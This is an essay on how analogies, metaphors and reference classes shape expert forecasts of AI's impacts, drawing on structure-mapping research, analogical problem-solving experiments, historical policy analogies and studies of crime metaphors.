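# How analogies and metaphors shape expert forecasts of AI's impacts

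## What an analogy contributes to a forecast

Experts who forecast the impacts of artificial intelligence (AI) try to predict what computer systems will be able to do and how that will change work, science, politics and the risks people face. Because those systems do not exist yet, experts often reason by analogy, comparing AI with something better known. Some compare it with a nuclear chain reaction or a collapsing star, others with the printing press or the spread of electricity. How far to trust a forecast that rests on an analogy depends on whether the two things are alike in the respect that matters to the forecast.

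In Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025), Harvard mathematician Mark Kisin said he expects mathematics to come to resemble the humanities, perhaps in the next 10 to 100 years. He pointed out that English departments mostly employ people who critique literature and few who write it. Mathematicians might likewise become critics who study AI-generated proofs and teach them in seminars.

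The source of this analogy, the familiar case, is the English department. The target, the unfamiliar case, is a mathematics department in an age of capable AI. A mapping pairs the parts of one with the parts of the other: novels with proofs, novelists with AI systems, and literary critics with mathematicians. It also pairs relations, so the critic's relation to the novel corresponds to the one the future mathematician would have to the machine's proof. In structure-mapping theory, a psychological account of analogy, these shared relations matter most. Kisin's transferred conclusion is that a discipline can survive by studying works that its own members do not make.

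A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that bears on the transferred conclusion. One here is that no machine had taken over the writing of novels when English departments filled up with critics. These departments are evidence that a department of critics can exist, but not that a department of makers would survive being turned into one. Proofs also differ from novels in that software can check them. Lean, a program that many mathematicians now use, verifies that each step follows from the last, so a machine could take over part of the critic's job too. Nothing in the source corresponds to the "10 to 100 years", so Kisin must have got that range from somewhere else, presumably from a sense of how fast AI is improving.

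### From metaphor to reference class

A metaphor describes one thing in words that belong to another, usually without stating how the two correspond. In *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), a survey of comparisons for AI, Matthijs Maas adopts a definition of metaphor as "an implied comparison", while an analogy also has "a resulting predictive or explanatory effect". Maas then uses the two words more or less interchangeably, which is reasonable in a study of policy debate. The difference matters more in forecasting, because critics can challenge a correspondence when it is stated.

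According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), phrases such as "artificial brain" and "thinking machine" strongly influence what people expect of AI. The paper cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott's complaint about "wishful mnemonics": a programmer names a piece of code UNDERSTAND and comes to feel that the system understands. A forecaster who says "thinking machine" can adopt predictions about AI in the same way, without having to defend them.

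An analogy can develop into a mathematical model, in which equations between quantities replace the loose pairing of parts. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) describes an example. Behaviourist psychologists in the early 20th century studied how animals learn from reward. Their work influenced temporal-difference learning, a family of algorithms that correct their predictions using the difference between predicted and actual reward. Neuroscientists then used those algorithms to explain the activity of dopamine neurons as a signal of that difference.

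A reference class replaces the single comparison with a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their outcomes to inform the forecast. An outcome's base rate is its frequency within the class.

One comparison can take all four forms. Alex Davies, a researcher at DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is "like high fashion" because once technology brings a style to the mass market, fashionable people move on to something else. The phrase "mass-market proofs" alone would be a metaphor, and listeners would have to guess what followed from it. Davies's analogy matches clothes to theorems, cheap manufacture to AI, and designers to leading mathematicians, with the conclusion that leading mathematicians will abandon whatever kinds of problem AI makes easy.

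To turn this into a model, let *s* be the share of mathematicians who can get a given kind of theorem from a machine, and let the prestige of proving one be 1 − *s*. Suppose the leaders leave when prestige falls below one half. If *s* starts at 5% and doubles every year, they leave after a little over three years. If it doubles every three years, they leave after about ten. These numbers are invented, but they show that the date depends on the doubling time. Somebody would have to measure that among mathematicians, because it can't be inferred from the clothing trade.

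A forecaster building a reference class would look for earlier cases in which machines took over a demanding intellectual task, and check whether the experts moved on to other questions. In optimisation, computers reduced many proofs to calculation in the mid-20th century, and the subject drifted from pure to applied mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) recounts that after DeepMind's AlphaFold had effectively solved protein folding, biologists turned to what proteins do and how to design new ones. In Quanta Magazine's 2025 oral history of research on language processing, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts recalled working on whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion, a question that large language models have since pushed to the margins. The experts moved on in all three cases, which gives a base rate of 100%. Adding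 just one more case, chess, lowers it to 75%, because grandmasters still play even though computers have been better than any human for decades. The forecast therefore depends on which cases belong in the class, and that is notoriously hard to decide.

### What makes a forecast checkable

Ana Bastos, an Earth systems scientist at Leipzig University, told Quanta Magazine about a colleague who predicted that AI would solve climate modelling within five years, after which scientists could "throw physics in the trash bin". A checkable forecast needs a date, a criterion and a probability, and this one has only a date. Without a criterion, two people could look at the same climate models in 2030 and disagree about whether AI had "solved" climate modelling. Without a probability, nobody can tell whether the colleague was nearly certain or just speculating.

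Many expert forecasts have only two of these three elements, a date, a clear criterion and a numerical probability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Science in 2050* (Adam, 2026), sees "a good likelihood" that superintelligent AI will do all scientific research by 2050. The date is clear and the criterion is strict, but "a good likelihood" might mean 60% or 90%. Survey designers can avoid this ambiguity by asking for a number. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), part of a recurring survey of AI forecasts, asked 277 experts for the probability that AI will solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven famous problems in mathematics that each carried a million-dollar prize. Even with a numerical probability, someone would still have to judge whether AI's assistance was substantial.

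Once events have settled a set of forecasts, the Brier score measures how good they were. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability given to each event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the first happens. The squared differences between *p* and *o* are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, so the score is their mean, 0.18. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Someone who called the first two events certain and the third impossible would score 0.33, which is worse than answering 50% every time, because the second event did not happen.

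The score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p* should expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest (best) when *p* equals *q*. Overstating a view for effect therefore worsens the score on average. The score also depends on what probability Bostrom meant by his phrase. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 60% scores 0.36 and a forecast of 90% scores 0.81.

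Brewer's *When will computers be smarter than humans?* reports an average Brier score of 0.105 for Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts. A forecaster who always gave the correct answer a probability of about 68% would get the same score. Comparing scores is fair only when they cover the same questions, because easy questions produce low scores.

### Which question the comparison answers

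Brewer also made his own forecast that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) would arrive by 2025 and be "like contacting alien life". The comparison describes how strange the experience would be. It doesn't support the date, which Brewer jokingly said he got from "looking at Metaculus trends and squinting". A reader who doesn't separate the two may wrongly feel that the vivid comparison makes an early date more likely.

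An analogy may concern how fast AI will develop, how large its effects will be, how dangerous it is, who will gain from it, or what anyone can do about it. Evidence on one of these questions is often no evidence on the others, so it helps to ask which one a given analogy is about.

In *'I was seriously wrong'*, an article on experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, Croxton (2026) describes AI that speeds up research as a "runaway loop". Faster research yields better AI, which makes research faster again. The image is a claim about the pace of progress, not about whether the result would be good or bad.

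An analogy can describe how much change to expect and how long it will take without saying when it will start, and readers may add a starting date themselves. Forethought, a research organisation, invites readers to imagine a century of scientific and technological progress packed into ten years. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts on the forum LessWrong, originally listed this prediction with the date 2035. The compiler corrected the entry after a commenter objected that Forethought's decade begins only when transformative AI arrives, whenever that may be.

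*Top AI Researchers Terrified of a "Chernobyl Moment"* (Landymore, 2026) describes researchers' fear of an AI disaster that kills many people, or something worse, and turns the public everywhere against the technology. The phrase, which refers to the Soviet reactor that exploded in 1986, combines two conclusions, that a disaster will happen and that the public will then turn against AI. Chernobyl is decent evidence for how the public reacts to a technological disaster, but hardly any evidence for how likely AI is to cause one.

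An analogy can shape a forecast of who will gain from AI. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta Magazine that progress in the field now requires "huge, expensive artifacts", like the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. If so, only institutions that can afford them will be able to take part. The outlook is worse where the analogy fails, because governments pay for the collider and thousands of physicists share its results, whereas private companies own most of the largest AI models.

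Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology often concern what governments can do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that both technologies can bring great benefit or great harm, that both pose society-wide risks, and that a growing number of studies draw lessons for governing AI from the nuclear precedent. These lessons concern institutions and include no timetable. A page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about AI risk, titled *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, uses the nuclear precedent to argue that one can see a technology coming without knowing when it will arrive. The claim is modest, and the page's example supports it. When the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first would be ready for testing in six years.

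Sometimes a comparison only helps to lay out the possibilities. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes five scenarios for AI. It is modeled on the work of Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that correspond to different answers to the central open questions of complexity theory and cryptography. No theorem will determine which AI scenario is the real one, as mathematics does for Impagliazzo's worlds, but the list works well enough for checking that a forecaster has not forgotten an outcome.

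### The range of comparisons in use

Maas collected 55 analogies for AI that experts, policymakers and the public have used, and sorted them under five themes.

| Theme | What the comparisons concern | Some examples | What one of them stresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Brain, alien, black box, trick | Black box: opacity, loss of human control |
| Operation | How AI works | Evolutionary process, agent, stochastic parrot | Parrot: mimicry without understanding, fundamental limits |
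| Relation | How people relate to AI | Tool, animal, "mind children" | Animal: possible rights, liability for harm |
| Function | How people use AI | Weapon, labour substitute, the new electricity | Electricity: use across all sectors, effects on inequality |
| Impact | Side-effects, risks and benefits | Pollutant, revolutionary technology, existential risk | Revolution: change on the scale of the industrial revolution |

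The choice of analogy can decide a practical question. Maas's survey for the Institute for Law & AI notes that lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and that each comparison has different consequences for whether the weapons are lawful. However, many of the survey's 55 entries forecast nothing on their own. Calling AI a black box describes it as it is now, and a forecaster has to add a claim about what opacity will lead to. Maas also holds that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That may be adequate for policy debate, but it is too lenient for forecasting, where a dated prediction drawn from an analogy can turn out to be false.

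*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from members of the public, who compared it to a dog that does what it thinks its trainer wants, a maid who needs supervision, and a fairy godmother. The dog and maid metaphors both imply that a person stays in charge.

For *Where Do Scientists Think This Is All Going?*, part of a 2025 series on AI and science, Quanta Magazine interviewed close to 100 computer scientists, biologists, physicists, mathematicians and others, and ended each interview by asking where they saw "all of this going" in the next five to ten years. The question has a time window but no criterion for judging the answers and no request for a probability. It invites imagery, and the magazine used some itself, writing that AI "appeared to erupt suddenly out of nowhere" and covered the world in ash. An eruption suggests that nobody could have seen AI coming. Yet Brubaker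 (2025), introducing the same series in *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that AI "didn't come from nowhere" and traced its roots back decades. Brubaker thought that if the replies had a unifying theme, it was that the future of AI remains profoundly uncertain.

Comparisons that experts made elsewhere in the series show where some of them disagree. Ronen Eldan, a mathematician at OpenAI, recalled a colleague's prediction that mathematicians "will be like pianists today", who play other people's compositions and still draw an audience. Like Kisin, this colleague assumed that machines would do the composing. But pianists earn their living from ticket sales, whereas critics earn theirs from teaching students, and it is not obvious who would pay to hear a proof. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal thought that mathematicians would be "more like physicists",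 who guess first and are often wrong. Jennifer Listgarten, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared AI to the internet or the microscope, as a way to get results faster.

Comparing AI to a microscope implies that scientists stay in charge, while comparing it to a composer casts them as pianists playing someone else's score. Experts who choose between these analogies have probably already decided how much they expect AI to do, so the analogy expresses that belief more than it supports it. Brubaker points out that engineers usually specify exactly how a machine works, whereas AI systems learn from data and develop internal mechanisms that nobody really understands. This difference bears on Listgarten's choice of analogy.

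The same contrast appears outside Quanta. In *Where Is A.I. Taking Us?*, The New York Times asked eight experts about AI's next five years. According to Daily Tribune's *Where will AI bring the world?* (2026), Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, expected AI to become boring and fade into the background like GPS or spreadsheets. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used no comparison. She doubted that AI would have cured cancer by the end of that period, which is much easier to check than Frosst's forecast.

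Meanwhile the technology has moved quickly. In April 2025 the microbiologist José Penadés told Quanta Magazine that the reasoning skills of generative AI were still quite weak. In 2026 the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague assembled a test from unpublished research problems, each of which takes a leading physicist about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the best models could solve about 60% of the problems in September, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of the finished set. These results don't affect Kisin's analogy to critics in an English department or Eldan's to pianists, because neither analogy includes a rate of progress. They could affect the forecast of "10 to 100 years", but that forecast was not derived from the analogy to critics.

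## How people find analogies and draw conclusions from them

Kisin compared future mathematicians to literary critics, and Eldan's colleague compared them to pianists. Psychologists divide the process of finding and using such comparisons into four steps. Someone who faces an unfamiliar situation recalls a familiar one (retrieval), pairs up the parts of the two (alignment), carries a conclusion from the familiar situation to the unfamiliar one (projection) and checks whether it is believable (evaluation). People are much better at alignment than at retrieval, and evaluation is unusually hard when the unfamiliar situation lies in the future.

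### Structure-mapping, step by step

A lot of later work builds on the account in *Structure-Mapping*, by the psychologist Gentner (1983). Her main example is the physicist Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. Most people know that the sun is yellow, that it is hotter and more massive than the planets, that it attracts them and that they revolve around it, but nobody who hears the comparison concludes that the nucleus is yellow.

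Gentner distinguishes attributes, which belong to one object ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which connect two or more ("the sun attracts the planet"). When people match a source to a target, they drop the attributes and try to keep the relations. In the analogy between the solar system and the atom, they match the sun to the nucleus and the planet to the electron because the members of each pair have the same role in those relations.

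Some relations drop out too. "More massive than" carries over to the atom but "hotter than" does not, although the two have the same form. Gentner's explanation is the systematicity principle: people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, especially one that causes or mathematical laws hold together. Mass belongs to such a system, as the equations for the two forces show:

Solar system: *F* = *G* × *m*(sun) × *m*(planet) / *R*²

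Atom: *F* = *C* × *q*(nucleus) × *q*(electron) / *R*²

In both equations, *F* is the strength of the attraction, *R* is the distance between the two bodies, and *G* and *C* are constants. Electric charges, *q*, take the place of masses, *m*. The force on a body also equals its mass times its acceleration, so the lighter body accelerates more and moves more. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it. The sun's temperature does not affect the orbits.

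People use projection to fill gaps in their knowledge of the target. Someone who knows that the sun's attraction makes the planets revolve, but knows only that the nucleus attracts the electron, will conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus. Gentner's other example compares heat to water. The hearer may know that a vessel of water has a lid and that water flows out if someone punctures the vessel. When the hearer thinks about a warm house in winter, the lid suggests only that the house has a roof, while the puncture suggests that heat will escape. People prefer the comparison with the puncture because it links a cause to its effect.

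There is some direct evidence for this preference. Gentner had people write their interpretations of comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb", and independent judges found far more relations than attributes in the answers. People also gave the highest aptness ratings to the analogies for which they had written the most relations.

The last step is to check the conclusion. According to Gentner's encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (2025), it must fit the mapping, must not contradict what is already known about the target and, if the person has a goal, should be relevant to that goal. Rutherford's orbiting electron fits the mapping but contradicts what is known about atoms. Under classical physics, an orbiting charge radiates energy, so the electron would spiral into the nucleus almost at once, but atoms last. Niels Bohr had to add the rule that electrons can occupy only certain orbits,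 which has no counterpart in the solar system.

Systematicity makes a conclusion attractive before anyone has checked whether it is true, and Gentner treats the conclusion's plausibility as a separate matter. Physicists could check the idea of an orbiting electron against real atoms, but a forecaster who uses an analogy to draw a conclusion about AI in 2040 can't yet observe that AI, and may end up trusting the conclusion because it is coherent.

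### The radiation problem

Gentner's 1983 theory mostly concerns what people do once they have both source and target in mind. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested whether people connect the two in the first place. Students in their experiments tried to solve a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The best answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet.

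Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Every road to it is mined so that small groups can pass safely but a whole army would set off the mines. The general divides the army, sends each group down a different road, and has them all arrive together. The story closely matches the tumour problem, although the mines threaten the army, whereas the rays threaten the surrounding tissue. Other students read about a general who divides an army in the same way to put on a parade that a dictator has demanded. The table gives the share of students who thought of converging rays, including those whose idea was incomplete.

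| What students read beforehand | Told that a story might help? | Found the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No story | – | 8% |
| Parade story | Yes | 49% |
| Fortress story | Yes | 76% |
| Fortress story, memorised along with two unrelated stories | Yes | 92% |
| Fortress story, memorised along with two unrelated stories | No | 20% |
| Fortress story, memorised on its own | No | 41% |

The general uses the same solution in the parade and fortress stories, so the difference of 27 percentage points comes from the problem he faces, which resembles the doctor's only when the general has an enemy to overcome. People given a hint were evidently comparing causes and obstacles as well as copying a solution.

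Without a hint, most students never started applying the story to the problem. The 92% and 20% come from groups of only 12 and 15 students, and Gick and Holyoak thought that perhaps only one of the 15 had actually used the story. Both groups remembered it equally well. Other studies support the pattern. Pedone (2001) summarises the typical results: about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, 30% solve it with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50% solve it after a hint. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* repeated the comparison and also found a clear benefit from the hint.

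People can reason well from shared structure but often fail to find it, because they have only the target in mind and search memory using whatever stands out in it. A tumour brings doctors to mind, not generals. Once somebody points to the fortress, the person can compare the two cases and work through the correspondences one at a time. Gentner suggested in 1983 that the easier a match is to find, the less it may explain. Cases that look alike are easy to find because almost any feature can serve as a reminder, but they share so many features that it is hard to tell which ones matter. A distant case shares fewer features, but these are more likely to include the causes. Relying on appearance is still sensible in everyday life, because things that look alike often work in similar ways.

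Critics objected that memorising stories for an experimenter is artificial. The psychologists Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar found that people came up with many more analogies when they were trying to persuade somebody, but those people may have been inventing analogies instead of remembering them. According to Gentner's 2025 entry, the psychologists Trench and Minervino avoided this problem by using films that people had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When a new scenario resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film to argue their case. When only the underlying structure matched, 30% did, so structural retrieval was much less common but not rare.

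Timing may also help. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people noticed a useful analogue without a hint when they came across it after getting stuck on the problem. Gick and Holyoak had tried something similar and found no benefit. Of the students who read the fortress story after a first attempt at the puzzle, 35% then solved it without a hint, compared with 41% of those who read the story first.

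Students also transferred bad ideas by analogy. In one experiment they had to solve the general's problem themselves, and 24 of the 45 suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road. Ten of those 24 then proposed spreading the rays out over time, compared with three of the other 21. That can't work, because the rays would still affect healthy tissue and tumour equally. Some students may have known this, since Gick and Holyoak had asked them to write down even ideas they rejected.

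A good analogy also discouraged people from looking for alternatives. Students who read no story proposed an average of 2.12 solutions besides the converging rays, while those who read the fortress story proposed 1.17. Of the students with no story, 28% thought of protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with only 2% of those with the fortress story. One student liked the converging rays "so much that it's hard to come up with any others". This hardly matters for a puzzle with one best answer, but a forecaster has to think of several possible futures before dividing probability among them.

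### Irrelevant cues and rival mappings

If surface features control retrieval, an irrelevant detail could determine which precedent comes to mind. Thomas Gilovich tested this in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981) by asking 42 political science students to advise on an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small democratic neighbour. Some read a version that echoed the period after the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Refugees fled in boxcars, and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read a version that echoed the Vietnam War, in which refugees fled in small boats and the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during that war. Students who read the first version recommended a more forceful American response. They did not rate the crisis as more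 similar to the Second World War than the others did, so they were probably unaware of the influence.

Forty-two students is a small sample, and the effect looks weaker in a much larger set of experiments. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) reports four experiments with 1,282 people in all. In two of them, participants read that either harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 or appeasement at Munich had led to the Second World War. They then read an article that described American policy towards Iran's nuclear programme as either uncompromising or conciliatory. Participants who applied the lesson should have expected a worse outcome when the United States seemed to be repeating the mistake they had read about.

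Across all four experiments, historical lessons shifted predictions by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The shift was 0.24 among people who reported knowing relatively little about the current situation and about zero among the better informed. One experiment did find an overall effect, in which participants who read that American strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998 had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001 expected less from Italy's intervention against Islamic State than those who read that the strikes had averted something worse. This result needs some caution because the paper's table of unadjusted averages shows the two groups in the opposite order.

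Gilovich's crisis was imaginary, so his students had little to go on besides the description, whereas people had already read about Iran in the news. Forecasting AI falls somewhere in between, because experts know a good deal about current systems, but a precedent could still strongly influence their answer to a question about 2040.

People can also accept the same analogy but disagree about what follows from it. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, supporters of war compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler. In the two days after the war began, Spellman and Holyoak (1992) asked 122 students the question in their paper's title, *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* Only 42 gave answers complete and conventional enough for the main analysis. Of these, 21 paired President Bush with Franklin Roosevelt and the United States with itself during World War II, while 13 paired Bush with Winston Churchill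 and the United States with Britain. The other eight mixed the two, for instance by pairing Bush with Churchill but the United States with itself.

That choice affected the rest of the mapping. Of the students who had not matched the United States with Britain but did find a match for Saudi Arabia, half chose Britain. No student who had matched the United States with Britain used it again for Saudi Arabia. Spellman and Holyoak compare this to the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, with all the cube's corners changing places together.

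In a follow-up experiment, 76 other students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but stressing different people and events. A history that stressed Churchill and Britain mostly produced the Churchill mapping, and one that stressed Roosevelt and American supplies mostly produced the Roosevelt mapping. Histories designed to produce a mixture mostly didn't, and 88% of the students with clear answers gave a coherent mapping. So a writer can change what an analogy implies by choosing which true facts to tell. The two mappings here have quite different implications, because Churchill's Britain was at war from the start, whereas Roosevelt's America supplied arms and joined the fighting only after Japan attacked it.

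### Analogies in laboratories and in the Vietnam War

Unlike students, scientists and officials know their subject, care about the answer, and have colleagues who will argue with them. In the 1990s Kevin Dunbar sat in on meetings at leading molecular biology laboratories and recorded how the scientists reasoned. He counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, and all but two came from biology. A researcher with a puzzling result would usually compare it with another experiment on the same organism, or with a similar gene in a different organism. The scientists used distant analogies mainly to explain things to one another. They often forgot later which analogies they had used.

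Dunbar's biologists were therefore finding structural matches without hints, but mostly between closely related subjects, where things that look alike tend to work alike. They could also test their conclusions with another experiment. Comparisons between AI and a collapsing star or the printing press are more like the distant analogies that the biologists reserved for explanation, and forecasters can't quickly test them with an experiment.

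In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used documents and interviews to examine how American officials used analogies when they decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of ground troops to the South. Officials used Munich to judge what was at stake, since it implied that aggression would spread if nobody resisted it. The Korean War suggested that intervention could work, because American forces had kept the South from falling to the communist North. It also suggested that China might intervene, as it had in 1950 when American troops advanced towards its border. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued that the United States could lose, pointing to Dien Bien Phu, where the French army had surrendered to Vietnamese forces in 1954.

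Sceptics think that leaders choose a policy first and look for historical analogies afterwards. Khong replies that the Korean analogy helps explain which kind of intervention President Johnson chose in Vietnam. Harsher options were available, and Johnson's preference for gradual escalation makes sense if he was afraid of bringing China in again. Officials also used the analogies in private, where they had no public to persuade. This is good evidence that Korea influenced them, but it doesn't show how much, because they could have worried about China in 1965 without thinking of the Korean War.

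They did evaluate analogies. Ball pointed out that in Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate, many allies with troops in the field, a stable government to defend and an open invasion to repel, and that Vietnam offered none of these on the same scale. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote a memo on why America in 1965 was not France in 1954. Each noticed the disanalogies in the comparison he opposed. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* criticises the Munich lesson on different grounds, namely that it presents a choice between appeasement and resistance and leaves out the possibility of combining them.

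### What expertise protects against

Gentner's 2025 entry reports that as people learn a field, they get better at recalling cases that resemble the current one only in structure. This may be because the field's technical terms name relations that a beginner has to work out. For example, an epidemiologist who has a word for exponential spread can use it to recall other cases of it, even ones that don't look like epidemics.

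Knowledge may also make people rely less on a precedent that somebody else supplies, but the knowledge that matters seems to be knowledge of the target. In the experiments on Iran, Ghilani and colleagues found that people who reported knowing more about current events relied less on the lesson they had read, whereas knowing more about Versailles or Munich made no apparent difference. The evidence is modest, because people rated their own knowledge, and when Ghilani and colleagues added a true-or-false quiz in the last experiment, they found no effect of either kind of knowledge. If the result holds, someone who studies how people use AI now might rely less on the printing-press analogy for AI, but a historian of printing would have no such advantage.

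Experience in a field doesn't reliably protect people from being swayed by irrelevant similarities. In the other two studies in Gilovich's paper, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. The samples were tiny, but unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the result, because judging players is part of a coach's job. Experience doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence either. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that the intuitions of about 2,000 national security officials were "overwhelmingly overconfident".

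### What to expect of AI forecasters

Nobody seems to have run these experiments on people who forecast AI, so the predictions here are inferred from studies of students, coaches and officials. If surface features guide which analogies people recall, the precedent experts name should depend on how a question describes the technology. Researchers could test this with two descriptions of an AI system that give the same cost, ability and rate of adoption, but say that it writes documents in one and runs machinery in the other. Experts should think of the printing press more often when the system writes documents, and of electricity or the steam engine more often when it runs machinery. Asking them for a past technology that faced the same bottleneck, whatever it looked like, should reduce this difference, much as the hint helped people with the radiation problem.

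Forecasters who agree on an analogy may still apply it differently. Suppose they all compare AI to the printing press. Some will match AI systems to the press and people to authors, while others will match AI systems to authors and people to readers. An accurate history of printing that stresses either the machines or the writers should push forecasters towards the corresponding mapping, and few should mix the two. The two groups should then make different forecasts about jobs for writers, even though everyone would say they were reasoning from the same case.

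A vivid precedent should also lead forecasters to list fewer possible outcomes before they assign probabilities. This would be easy to test by giving half of them a precedent and comparing how many outcomes each half lists.

The same person should be swayed less by analogies on questions they know more about. A machine-learning engineer should be influenced less by an analogy about what AI systems will be able to do than by one about wages, and a labour economist should show the reverse. An experiment to test this would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about 15.7/*d*² people in each of two groups. They would need about 270 per group to detect the shift of 0.24 that Ghilani and colleagues found among the less informed, and about 2,450 to detect the overall average of 0.08. If they split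 the LEAP survey's 277 experts into two groups, they could reliably detect only a shift of about a third of a standard deviation or more.

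## Experiments on whether metaphors change what people expect

In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students read a whole story before they tried to solve the tumour problem. A metaphor can be a single word, and the reader has to work out what corresponds to what. To test whether such a small cue affects judgment, psychologists give two groups of people the same facts with different metaphors and compare their answers.

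### Crime as a beast or a virus

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on rising crime in the imaginary city of Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city, and half that it was "a virus infecting" it. Later in the report, crime was either "lurking in" or "plaguing" every neighbourhood, to match the metaphor. Both versions gave the same statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 in three years. The students then wrote what Addison should do.

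Before the experiment, 28 other people imagined a real beast or virus loose in a city. They all wanted to catch the beast and kill or cage it, and they wanted to trace the virus to its source and stop it spreading. If readers applied these remedies to crime, the beast metaphor should make them favor police and prisons, and the virus metaphor should make them favor social reforms such as improving schools and reducing poverty.

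Of the students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The effect size, measured by Cohen's *w* (the square root of the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of answers), is √(13.94/455), or about 0.17. By convention, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. The virus metaphor made enforcement a less common answer, but most students in both groups still proposed it.

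Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran four online experiments to find out what the effect depended on. In the last two, people chose which of four issues to investigate instead of proposing a solution.

| Where the metaphor appeared | Answers analysed | Enforcement, beast | Enforcement, virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the report (students) | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | 246 | 71% | 54% |
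| Only in a synonym task before the report | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence, choice of issue | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the last sentence, choice of issue | 172 | 31% | 36% |

The metaphor had an effect only when it described crime and came early in the text. Just thinking of a synonym for "beast" made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky argue that readers use the metaphor to interpret what follows, so they understand a sentence about the city's weakened "defense systems" differently depending on whether crime is described as an attacking beast or a spreading virus.

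Few people noticed the metaphor's influence. When the students underlined the part of the report that had influenced them most, only 3% chose the metaphor, and most chose the statistics, which were the same for everyone. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), also by Thibodeau and Boroditsky, found an effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read. Gilovich's students were probably also unaware that references to Munich or Vietnam had influenced them. A forecaster may therefore sincerely believe that a metaphor played no part in a prediction when it did.

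All of these questions were about what a city should do. Someone could switch from prisons to schools without changing their mind about how much crime Addison will have next year, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

### The replications

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a third group, who read that crime was a "problem". Without this group, a difference between the beast and virus groups couldn't show which metaphor had influenced people, or whether both had. They also wrote versions of the report without its other metaphors, in case phrases like "defense systems have weakened" influenced people too. Participants ranked five policies, and their score was the number of enforcement policies in their top two, from 0 to 2.

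The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of four experiments. In the largest, with 1,026 Americans, the average score was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem. The other three experiments had about 250 people each and less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, so the largest experiment matters most.

In the two experiments that also asked for a ranking beforehand, people moved towards enforcement whichever version they read. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. Steen and colleagues think that reading about crime was enough to cause this shift. But the first ranking was about the country's top ten cities and the second was about a single city with soaring crime, so the change of question may explain part of the rise.

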